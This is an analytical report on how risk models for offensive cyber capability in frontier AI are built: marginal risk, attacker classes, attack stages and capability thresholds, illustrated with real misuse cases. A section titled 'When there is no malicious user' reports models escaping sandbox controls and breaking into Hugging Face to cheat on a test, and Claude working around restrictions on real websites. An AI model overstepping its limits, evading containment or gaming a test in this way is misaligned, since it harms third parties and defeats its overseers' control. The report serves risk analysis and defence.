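# Risk models for offensive cyber capability in frontier AI, and how they set the limit of acceptable capability

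## What a cyber risk model contains

A cyber risk model is a structured account of how an AI model's hacking ability could lead to harm, how likely that harm is, and how large it would be. AI companies, researchers and lawmakers use risk models to decide how capable an AI model can become before its developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or stop work on it.

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models test whether a new model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Even if it can, the test doesn't show who would use the model in an attack, whether they could manage the rest of the attack, what they would hit, or what the damage would cost. A risk model is needed to address those questions, but Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, found few published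 ones that do. They point out that without a risk model, it is hard to tell whether a weak test score makes an AI model safe or a strong score makes it too dangerous.

### Flaws, exploits and uplift

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills. According to Halstead and Righetti, frontier models in 2025 were good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at exploiting them; their ability to exploit them improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability the vendor does not yet know about, so it has no patch. Attackers can still exploit it for a while after the vendor finds out, because the vendor needs time to release a patch and users need more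 time to install it.

Uplift is the improvement AI gives an attacker in success, speed, number of attacks or choice of targets. It can only be judged against a baseline, which is the situation without the AI model. The risk the model adds to that baseline is its marginal risk.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and writers choose different baselines. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US government's standards agency, recommends comparing a new model with whatever attackers can already get, including existing AI models and ordinary hacking software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti's baseline is a world in which AI stops improving. A model that is only as capable as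 one already on the market adds almost nothing to the risk under NIST's baseline, but may add a lot under Murray and colleagues'. Estimates of marginal risk therefore can't be compared without knowing the baseline each one uses.

### From actor to damage

Following NIST, Halstead and Righetti sort risk models by four features: the type of attack, the capability that makes it possible, the threat actor, and the harmful outcome. In their own risk model, for example, an actor of any kind releases worms (malware that spreads by itself) that destroy data and cause widespread economic damage, and unusually powerful exploits make the worms possible. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI treat the target as a separate feature. A risk model therefore covers an actor, a capability, an attack, a target and the resulting damage, in the order harm would unfold.

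The actor comes first because how useful an AI capability is depends on who uses it. A criminal group and a state would use automated vulnerability discovery in different ways, so NIST treats them as separate cases. It suggests grouping actors by motivation (money, espionage, sabotage, ideology) and by sophistication, which separates groups with zero-days and custom tools from those that rely on off-the-shelf ones. Several risk models grade sophistication on a five-step scale of operational capacity, from a hobbyist's attempt to the top-priority work of the most capable states. An actor must also be willing to attack, and Halstead and Righetti estimate willingness separately from ability.

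A risk model should describe a capability more specifically than "can find vulnerabilities". NIST notes that common website flaws differ greatly in difficulty and impact from flaws in hardened systems such as firewalls or operating systems. The description should also cover reliability, because an attacker who can retry in private may do well with an AI model that usually fails, while an attacker facing a closely watched target may need it to work the first time.

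A cyber risk model also covers the attack as a whole. NIST points out that harm often depends on a chain of tasks, and that AI may help with only some of them. Risk modellers therefore look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most would-be attackers, because help with that step changes the risk most. Halstead and Righetti place the bottleneck for data-damaging worms at writing the exploit. Espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure demand a much broader set of abilities, so a test of exploit writing is fairly informative about worms but much less so about espionage.

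For the target, NIST advises developers to ask which defences an AI model would face, such as email filters and intrusion detection, and how defenders would adapt. Halstead and Righetti measure damage as economic losses in dollars, as do Murray and colleagues. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that this leaves out other effects. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did relatively little economic damage but may have had important geopolitical effects. They still use economic losses because these are easier to quantify and depend less on classified information.

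Once a modeller has the parts, multiplication turns them into a number. Murray and colleagues define risk as the frequency with which attackers set a chain of events in motion, times the probability that the chain runs to its end, times the harm that results. They split the frequency in two, which gives four factors:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

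They estimate the factors first for the baseline and then for attackers with AI, and the difference is what AI adds.

NIST describes three ways AI could change these factors. Accessibility brings in new actors, automation lets each actor attempt more attacks, and attainment raises the share of attempts that succeed. In NIST's worked example of automation, AI completely takes over a task that fills 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the same attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion to attempts, the new risk is 1.25 times the baseline and the marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline.

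Harm probably would not grow in exact proportion, and NIST gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The true increase would be smaller if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if cheaper attacks attract people who previously did not bother. Scaling up a baseline also works poorly for rare disasters, which have no steady yearly flow of attacks to scale. For those, NIST suggests multiplying the impact of the event by the increase in its likelihood.

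### Threat models, thresholds and residual risk

A risk model starts from a capability and traces how it could lead to harm anywhere in society. Security engineers have long used the term "threat model" more narrowly, for a description of a particular system's likely adversaries, the paths they could take and the defences in their way. AI companies often say "threat model" when they mean a risk model, and Halstead and Righetti use the two terms interchangeably, so readers have to work out from context which one a writer means.

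Developers use two kinds of threshold to decide how to act on a risk model's results. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards or stops. A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm that the developer, or a regulator, will not accept. Murray and colleagues cite an example of a risk threshold from aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, whatever the aircraft's design.

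Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a procedure in which an internal safety group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and then advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. A very capable model can pose little residual risk if its safeguards are good. But Murray and colleagues point out that a capability too weak to cause concern by itself may become worrying in combination with another.

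Halstead and Righetti write that a company can use a risk model to estimate how much harm to expect from a capability, but not to determine whether that much harm is unacceptable. They see little agreement on where to set the risk threshold.

### If-then policies

Most developers that have published a safety policy use a simpler arrangement, the if-then commitment. The company uses a risk model, often a purely verbal one, to identify an ability that would make severe harm much easier, and defines that ability as a capability threshold. It tests new models for the ability. If a model has it, the company must apply stronger safeguards, and many policies also require it to hold the model back until those safeguards are ready.

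Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls the trigger a "tripwire capability" and gives expertise in weapons of mass destruction as its example. The approach is appealing largely because it requires expensive precautions only for the models that pose the risk. Anthropic (2026) describes its September 2023 policy, the first of its kind, in the same terms. A model that passed a certain level of ability would require stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the trained model's numerical parameters.

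Other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Regulators also refer to capabilities when setting rules. The passages METR quotes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require companies to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and allow them to add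 risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

Murray and colleagues object that such policies measure capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and not the risk itself. The objection seems right, if limited. A company considers the likely harm only when it writes the threshold, and later tests check only whether the model has the ability. If the number of willing attackers doubled the next year, or defenders secured the usual targets, the same model would get the same result.

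*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares four kinds of threshold. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. Risk thresholds address risk directly, but nobody can estimate future risk reliably. Thresholds that describe a harmful outcome focus on real-world damage, but companies find it hard to write realistic and complete scenarios. Capability thresholds are a practical compromise, because capability is a better guide to risk than computing power and is easier to measure than risk.

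Anthropic reports that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its clearest example is in biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are already available. Strict triggers also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this incentive among the company's justifications for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

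The new version of Anthropic's policy drops the commitment to pause and introduces Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months with an assessment of the overall level of risk. This is a step towards the measurement Murray and colleagues want, but a smaller one for cyberattacks, because Williams and Freund note that the same revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

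### The Frontier Model Forum's steps

An if-then policy is only as good as the reasoning that picked the threshold. For that reasoning the Frontier Model Forum recommends seven steps to its members, under the name of threat modelling:

1. Set out the attack as a sequence of stages, with the help of an established framework such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques.
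2. State the assumptions: the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, how capable the various actors are, and which vulnerabilities and intentions the model covers.
3. Identify scenarios, beginning with the worst outcomes. Past attacks, expert surveys and workshops can all suggest them. Each scenario should name an actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages and an estimated impact.
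4. Work out where in each scenario an attacker would need AI or gain a significant advantage from it, look for bottlenecks there, and concentrate safeguards on them.
5. Map the other factors that contribute to the risk, using data on real incidents and on common security flaws.
6. Consider linking each threat model to particular tests, so that a score bears on whether the scenario is feasible.
7. Update the whole as attackers change their methods and new evidence comes in.

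The third step includes an estimate of impact, but no step includes an estimate of likelihood, so a company could complete all seven and still have nothing to compare with a risk threshold. NIST's draft recommends estimating both for every scenario. The sixth step is the one that would connect a test result to harm, but the Frontier Model Forum offers it only as something to consider and lists the translation of test performance into risk among its open questions. In the meantime, the Forum advises companies to use several evaluations together to judge whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, since a single result is unlikely to settle it. The Forum considers it unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

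## Which attackers the models assume

Several risk models grade attackers on a scale of operational capacity taken from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND was advising AI companies on how to prevent the theft of their models, and the security a company needs depends on how capable the thieves are.

### The scale of operational capacity

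RAND numbers the five levels OC1 to OC5 and defines each by comparison. An OC3 operation, for instance, is about as capable as ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on it. An organisation that can carry out operations at one level can also carry out those at every level below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reuses the definitions unchanged.

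Each level describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. A capable hacker group works at OC2 when it attacks at random and at OC3 when it puts months of work into one victim. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

To count attackers, Halstead and Righetti turned the levels into five classes of threat actor, TA1 to TA5. An actor's class depends on the most capable operation it could carry out, so China is TA5 even when it runs a much simpler one. They treat each state as a single actor, however many hacking teams it has, and assume that all members of a class are equally capable. They took the numbers of actors from their small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, and describe these numbers as uncertain.

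| Level | People | Time | Budget | Matching actor class | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | TA1: hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | TA2: individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | TA3: well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
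| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | TA4: some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | TA5: the most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so "one level" of uplift can mean very different amounts of help. The levels also differ in resources other than money and people. An OC1 attacker starts with no infrastructure, while operations at OC4 and OC5 can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An AI model can't give a hobbyist legal cover, even though it can write code for them.

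OC3 is the most mixed level. As well as criminals, terrorists and industrial spies, it includes insiders such as disgruntled employees, who have much less skill and money but already have access. RAND groups them together because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. This grouping suits a company planning its security better than it suits a risk model, because the modeller also has to estimate how likely the members of a class are to attack, and a ransomware gang and a terrorist group have quite different reasons for attacking.

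### Why the choice of attacker matters

If a difficult part of an attack was holding back low-skilled people, an AI model that makes that part much easier adds attackers. The lowest class has about a million people, so even a small share of them would be a large addition. A model that helps the five or so states at the top adds no attackers, since those states could already carry out the attack, but it lets them work faster, attack more targets at once, or get into targets that were too well defended. In Murray and colleagues' formula, help for novices mainly raises the number of actors, while help for experts raises one or more of the other factors.

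Very powerful exploits are a good example. Halstead and Righetti report that brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. They argue that the price would collapse if lone hackers could write them, because there are so many lone hackers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has already developed some. An AI model that could write such exploits would give lone hackers a new capability and add to the NSA's supply, although Halstead and Righetti think these exploits are scarce even among states.

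Exploit prices may also overstate how much states save by using AI. RAND points out that states build tools and infrastructure they can reuse, so each further attack costs them far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

The assumed attacker also affects which safeguards look useful. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected that safeguards such as refusals would mainly hold back less skilled attackers, because more sophisticated ones could probably get around them.

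### Ability and willingness

To estimate willingness, Halstead and Righetti ask a narrow question: if the members of a class were able to launch a data-destroying worm, how likely is it that at least one of them would be willing to do so within a year? They answered it themselves and also put it to 4 experts and 13 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. These are the median answers:

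| Class | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures describe each class as a whole, not its typical member. There are so many hobbyists that the chance of at least one releasing a worm could be 99% even if almost all of them would refuse. The top class has only about five states, so a figure that high would mean that some of them were very willing to attack.

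The three groups roughly agree about TA1 and TA2, whose past attacks are on record. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers launched between four and nine worms intended to cause destruction, or about one a year. Such attacks then became rare, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to better defences rather than a loss of interest. For example, after Microsoft changed how Windows XP handled patches in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

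The answers for TA3 range from 4% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti base their low figure on the behaviour of criminal groups. Some of these groups were very likely capable of launching worms between 1998 and 2008, but they never launched one that they expected to cause country-scale destruction. Criminal groups want to make money without attracting too much attention. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers and became so notorious that the group behind it never used it for a significant attack. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested the DarkSide group after an attack on an American fuel pipeline company caused a diplomatic incident. Terrorist groups might care less about such consequences, though none is known to have launched a major worm.

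Halstead and Righetti also make a cruder estimate. Lone hackers outnumber TA3 groups by 10 to 100 times, so if both had the same mix of motives, the chance of a willing TA3 group would be roughly 2% to 17% a year. They think this may be too high, because the motives probably differ.

Among states, Halstead and Righetti worry most about North Korea. It released the WannaCry worm in 2017, apparently to raise money, and it has little internet infrastructure of its own for a worm to damage. But WannaCry brought in only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. Russia released the NotPetya worm against Ukraine, also in 2017. The worm hit companies in Russia too, and Russia has not released another since. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their own figures for TA3, TA4 and TA5.

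A model that counts every capable actor as an attacker will overestimate the risk. The most capable states could probably have released a broadly destructive worm at any time from 1998 to 2023, and none of them set out to do so. Halstead and Righetti note that other governments tolerate espionage in practice but not destructive attacks, so a state that uses a powerful exploit in a worm gives up a chance to spy with it.

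People who are willing to carry out an attack and have the hardest part of it may still be unable to manage the rest. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits that the NSA had developed. Some lone hackers would probably have been willing to put them in a destructive worm, but the two most damaging worms built with them came from North Korea and Russia. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all of the non-state hackers who would have wanted to build a comparable worm were unable to do so before most people had patched their computers.

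It is often unclear from history whether attackers were unwilling or unable to carry out an attack that never happened. North Korea has not released another worm on the scale of WannaCry, perhaps because targeted theft pays better, or perhaps because it lacks the exploits. Help from AI could lead to more worms if North Korea lacks the exploits, but would change little if the reason is that theft pays better.

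A modeller can also count willingness twice. RAND asked experts to score how feasible various methods of theft are at each level of operational capacity, and the scores already reflect whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks. Multiplying those scores by a separate estimate of willingness, as if they measured only ability, would understate the risk.

Attackers can cause more damage than they intend. Russia meant NotPetya to hurt Ukraine, and Halstead and Righetti think much of the worm's worldwide cost may have been accidental. A model limited to actors who wanted a global disaster would have left Russia out.

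### Two attacks from 2025

RAND's levels and the matching actor classes rank attackers by skill, with harder attacks needing more people with more expertise. Two attacks in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude models test that ranking.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, chose which data to take and used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team, and that an attack's complexity no longer showed how skilled the attacker was.

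How far this case contradicts the ladder depends on how skilled the criminal was to begin with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes someone with limited technical skills. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the same findings, refers to "a sophisticated cybercriminal", and the attacker gave Claude a written guide to their preferred methods. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who also described a sophisticated individual doing what might once have taken a team.

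By Anthropic's account, then, AI multiplied the output of someone who was already skilled. This account is weaker evidence that a novice could have done the same. The difference matters because some companies, including Microsoft, refer in their thresholds to the skill of the attacker the AI model would help.

The same Anthropic summary has clearer examples of low-skilled people. One criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package, but could not write or fix its core components without Claude. North Korea was also placing workers in remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. It used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place, but people who could not write basic code on their own were now passing technical interviews. A model that represents North Korea as a single TA4 actor could easily leave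 out this change, because the state stays in the same class even though it can put more people to work.

The other attacker ranked much higher. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one part of the operation Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to keep.

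The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Since the group was well resourced before it used Claude, the campaign mainly shows that AI can save a capable actor a lot of work. Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale. The best evidence for this is that most of the group's tools were freely available. But a less experienced group would still have to build the software that coordinated the tools and find someone who could spot Claude's mistakes.

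RAND's scale fits both attacks because it compares an operation with what a certain number of professionals could achieve, which still works when software does most of the labour. The actor classes need more care, because if a lone hacker with an AI agent can do the work of ten professionals, the number of actors in each class depends on which AI models those actors can get. A count that leaves out AI will therefore soon be out of date.

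### The cases from 2026

Anthropic now makes a stronger claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that the main difference between criminal groups and state-sponsored ones is no longer sophistication but intent. It measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and it gives examples from very different kinds of attacker:

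- One French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, went after 42 organisations, among them European political parties and media, and got inside at least 14.
- Criminals with suspected links to a group called ShinyHunters went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it.
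- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents searching for flaws in security products around the clock, and they found several that were previously unknown.

Classifying attackers by their tools is less reliable if undergraduates with AI agents can find several zero-days. NIST's draft guidelines, for example, use zero-days as one sign of a sophisticated group.

Even so, the claim that only intent now separates the classes goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and it can see only what people do with Claude. The cases therefore show that a lone attacker can run a large campaign, but not how many do. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts offers a wider sample on that question. The comparison between criminals and states also concerns digital work such as scouting, writing tools and sorting stolen data,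 while the upper levels of RAND's scale include human spies and physical operations too.

However, the cases may understate what is now possible, because all the attackers used models weaker than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those two models, which have extra safeguards.

Anthropic cautions that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also cautions that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy lets an attacker do more, faster and at lower cost, but the damage also depends on many other factors.

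The lower cost could affect willingness as well as ability. Anthropic argues that AI makes attacks cheaper while the possible rewards stay about the same, so targets that were not worth the effort become worth attacking. A risk model that estimates willingness once and then raises only its estimate of ability to account for AI would miss this. The argument is strongest for quiet theft. According to Halstead and Righetti, fear of arrest has kept criminal groups away from destructive worms, and cheaper labour does little to reduce that fear.

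### When there is no malicious user

Every attack discussed so far has involved a person who wanted to do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing its Astra model, adds a case in which nobody intends harm: the model itself takes actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI now guards against both this and malicious use as pathways to severe cyber harm. Unauthorised action is also a danger inside the company, while a model is still in development and has no outside users.

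In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off to show what the models could really do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were trying to cheat by stealing the answers.

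A risk modeller who started by asking who would want to attack Hugging Face would not have thought of OpenAI's own test. The closest category on RAND's scale is probably the insider, who is dangerous because of access rather than a large budget. But RAND's insiders are people, so a modeller can at least ask what might tempt them. The number of actors, the first factor in Murray and colleagues' formula, also has no obvious value here.

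Hugging Face, the victim, could not tell who was behind the attack. According to Willison, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the attack had come from its own test.

For a model acting on its own, the counterpart of willingness is how often it oversteps its instructions when it can. OpenAI built a test of this from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew to look for this situation, so the result doesn't establish how often Astra would overstep its instructions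 in a new one.

This also happens outside hacking tests. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, so the report is evidence that a model can be the actor during a company's routine work, but not that the resulting harm is severe.

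Both companies responded by limiting what their models could reach. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Vetting customers would not have prevented either company's incidents, though it is a sensible precaution against criminals and hostile states.

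## Which stages of an attack the models count

After deciding who the attacker is, a risk modeller chooses which steps of the attack to count. Modellers usually take these steps from one of two schemes that security teams already use to study ordinary attacks.

### The Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The American defence company Lockheed Martin developed the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven stages:

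1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious software.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw to make it run.
5. Installation: securing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised system from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as stealing data.

Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes the stages of the kill chain as steps that attackers "must complete in order to achieve their objective". According to ITPro's *What is a cyber kill chain?*, a defender only has to stop one of the seven stages, because the attacker has to get through all of them.

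ATT&CK comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and sorts attackers' behaviour by goal. MITRE calls each goal a tactic, and there are now 15:

| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource development | Set up resources for the operation |
| Initial access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
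| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, or make actions look normal |
| Defense impairment | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Work out what the environment contains |
| Lateral movement | Move through the environment |
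| Collection | Gather data of interest |
| Command and control | Communicate with compromised systems to control them |
| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

MITRE's ATT&CK framework listed 14 attack tactics until April 2026. That month, MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). Earlier work on AI risk uses the older list.

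The Kill Chain is a sequence of stages, while ATT&CK's tactics are goals that an attacker can skip or return to. For example, a spy who only copies documents does not need the impact tactic. ATT&CK is also far more detailed, with more than 200 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks.

### From stages to a dangerous capability

Some modellers assume that an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage. They estimate the chance of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones, and multiply these chances together. Murray and colleagues, for example, estimate the chance of success for each tactic. If the chance is 90% at each of the Kill Chain's seven stages, the whole attack succeeds 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time.

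With this method, AI matters most at the stages where attackers usually fail. Raising the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 100% doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases that chance by only a ninth. If the chance of success at any stage stays near zero, so does the chance for the whole attack, however much AI helps with the other stages. An AI model is therefore dangerous if it leaves the attacker with no very weak stage.

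The answer also depends on how finely the modeller divides the attack. With 14 steps at 90% each, the chance of success drops to about 23%. A modeller who uses ATT&CK therefore has to give each step a higher chance than one who uses the Kill Chain, or the risk will look smaller only because the list is longer. Retries also complicate the estimate, because an attacker who fails at one stage can often try it again or move on to another victim.

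Looking for the bottleneck is quicker because the modeller can pay much less attention to the other steps, as Halstead and Righetti do when they concentrate on exploit writing for worms. Under this approach, quite a narrow capability can count as dangerous. But the right step is hard to pick. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a critical bottleneck may occur at any stage of the kill chain, and once AI removes one bottleneck, the next-hardest step becomes the new one.

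Modellers can also ask whether AI could run the whole attack without human help. In that case the dangerous capability is linking the stages together, which means planning, noticing failures, changing course and carrying on for a long time. The Frontier Model Forum worries mainly about how many attacks such a system could carry out. A human team is limited by its people and hours, whereas an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping.

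Modellers using these approaches can reach different conclusions about the same AI model. Suppose one model writes excellent exploits but can do nothing else, and a second is mediocre at every stage but needs no human help. A modeller looking for a bottleneck would worry about the first model if attackers lack exploits, and would see little danger in the second. A modeller concerned with autonomous attacks would worry about the second, which could attack thousands of badly defended targets. If a modeller instead multiplies the chances of success at each stage, the conclusion depends on the attacker. The first model adds a lot for a skilled group that lacks only exploits, and almost nothing for a novice who would fail at the next stage anyway.

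A risk model that counts only attacks carried out without human help can set its limit on capability too high. A strict test for full autonomy would have excluded the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, because people still made the main decisions.

Perhaps for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing combines the approaches. It suggests "bottleneck assessments" of whether an AI model is significantly better than other available resources at four single steps (planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, and gaining higher privileges inside a system) and at carrying out a whole attack autonomously against a well-defended target.

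Testing a whole attack requires a cyber range, a simulated network where an AI system must move between machines. The Forum warns that ranges often have no defenders, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges released in June, includes some defences, such as decoy systems. The AI systems tested could find flaws, exploit them and extend a break-in, but they often set off the decoys, failed at long chains of steps after getting in, and gave different results from run to run. The researchers concluded that these systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Developers have released stronger models since, so the result is better evidence of where autonomous attacks tend to fail than of what AI can do now.

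### DeepMind's argument about cost

Much of the bottleneck analysis in AI safety follows a framework from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) begin by objecting that defenders learn little from a test score about what to do. If an AI model scores well at working out how a finished program functions, companies may still not know whether to make their programs harder to analyse, change how they respond to break-ins, or do nothing.

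Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure cost instead, by which they mean time, labour, specialist knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. Some stages of an attack have always been costly in this sense, which has kept most people from attempting sophisticated attacks. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of such stages. They define a bottleneck as a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance to intervene.

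Rodriguez and colleagues first assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They then look for the bottleneck stages in each attack and design tests of whether AI makes those stages cheaper. Finally, they propose combining the results into one score for each AI model, possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

The basket is based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as well as on incident databases and interviews with experts. The attempts covered the whole Kill Chain, from researching a target's staff to finding sensitive documents among stolen files. Google's analysis centred on known advanced hacking groups from more than 20 countries that had used its Gemini models, so it is a better guide to what states and established groups want from AI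 than to what hobbyists do.

Rodriguez and colleagues refer to seven types of attack but list six:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- zero-day attacks

They chose types of attack that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, but the types overlap. The 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot appears under phishing, although ransomware is also one of their examples of malware. Adding up the estimated risk of each type would therefore count some attacks twice.

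The single score is the weakest part of the proposal, because an average can hide a bottleneck. If a stage accounts for a fifth of an expert's costs and AI does it for free, the expert saves 20%. A novice who could never have completed that stage gains much more, because the attack becomes possible. An average across all stages would show the same modest saving in both cases. Rodriguez and colleagues published test results and a chart of where costs might fall, but no overall score.

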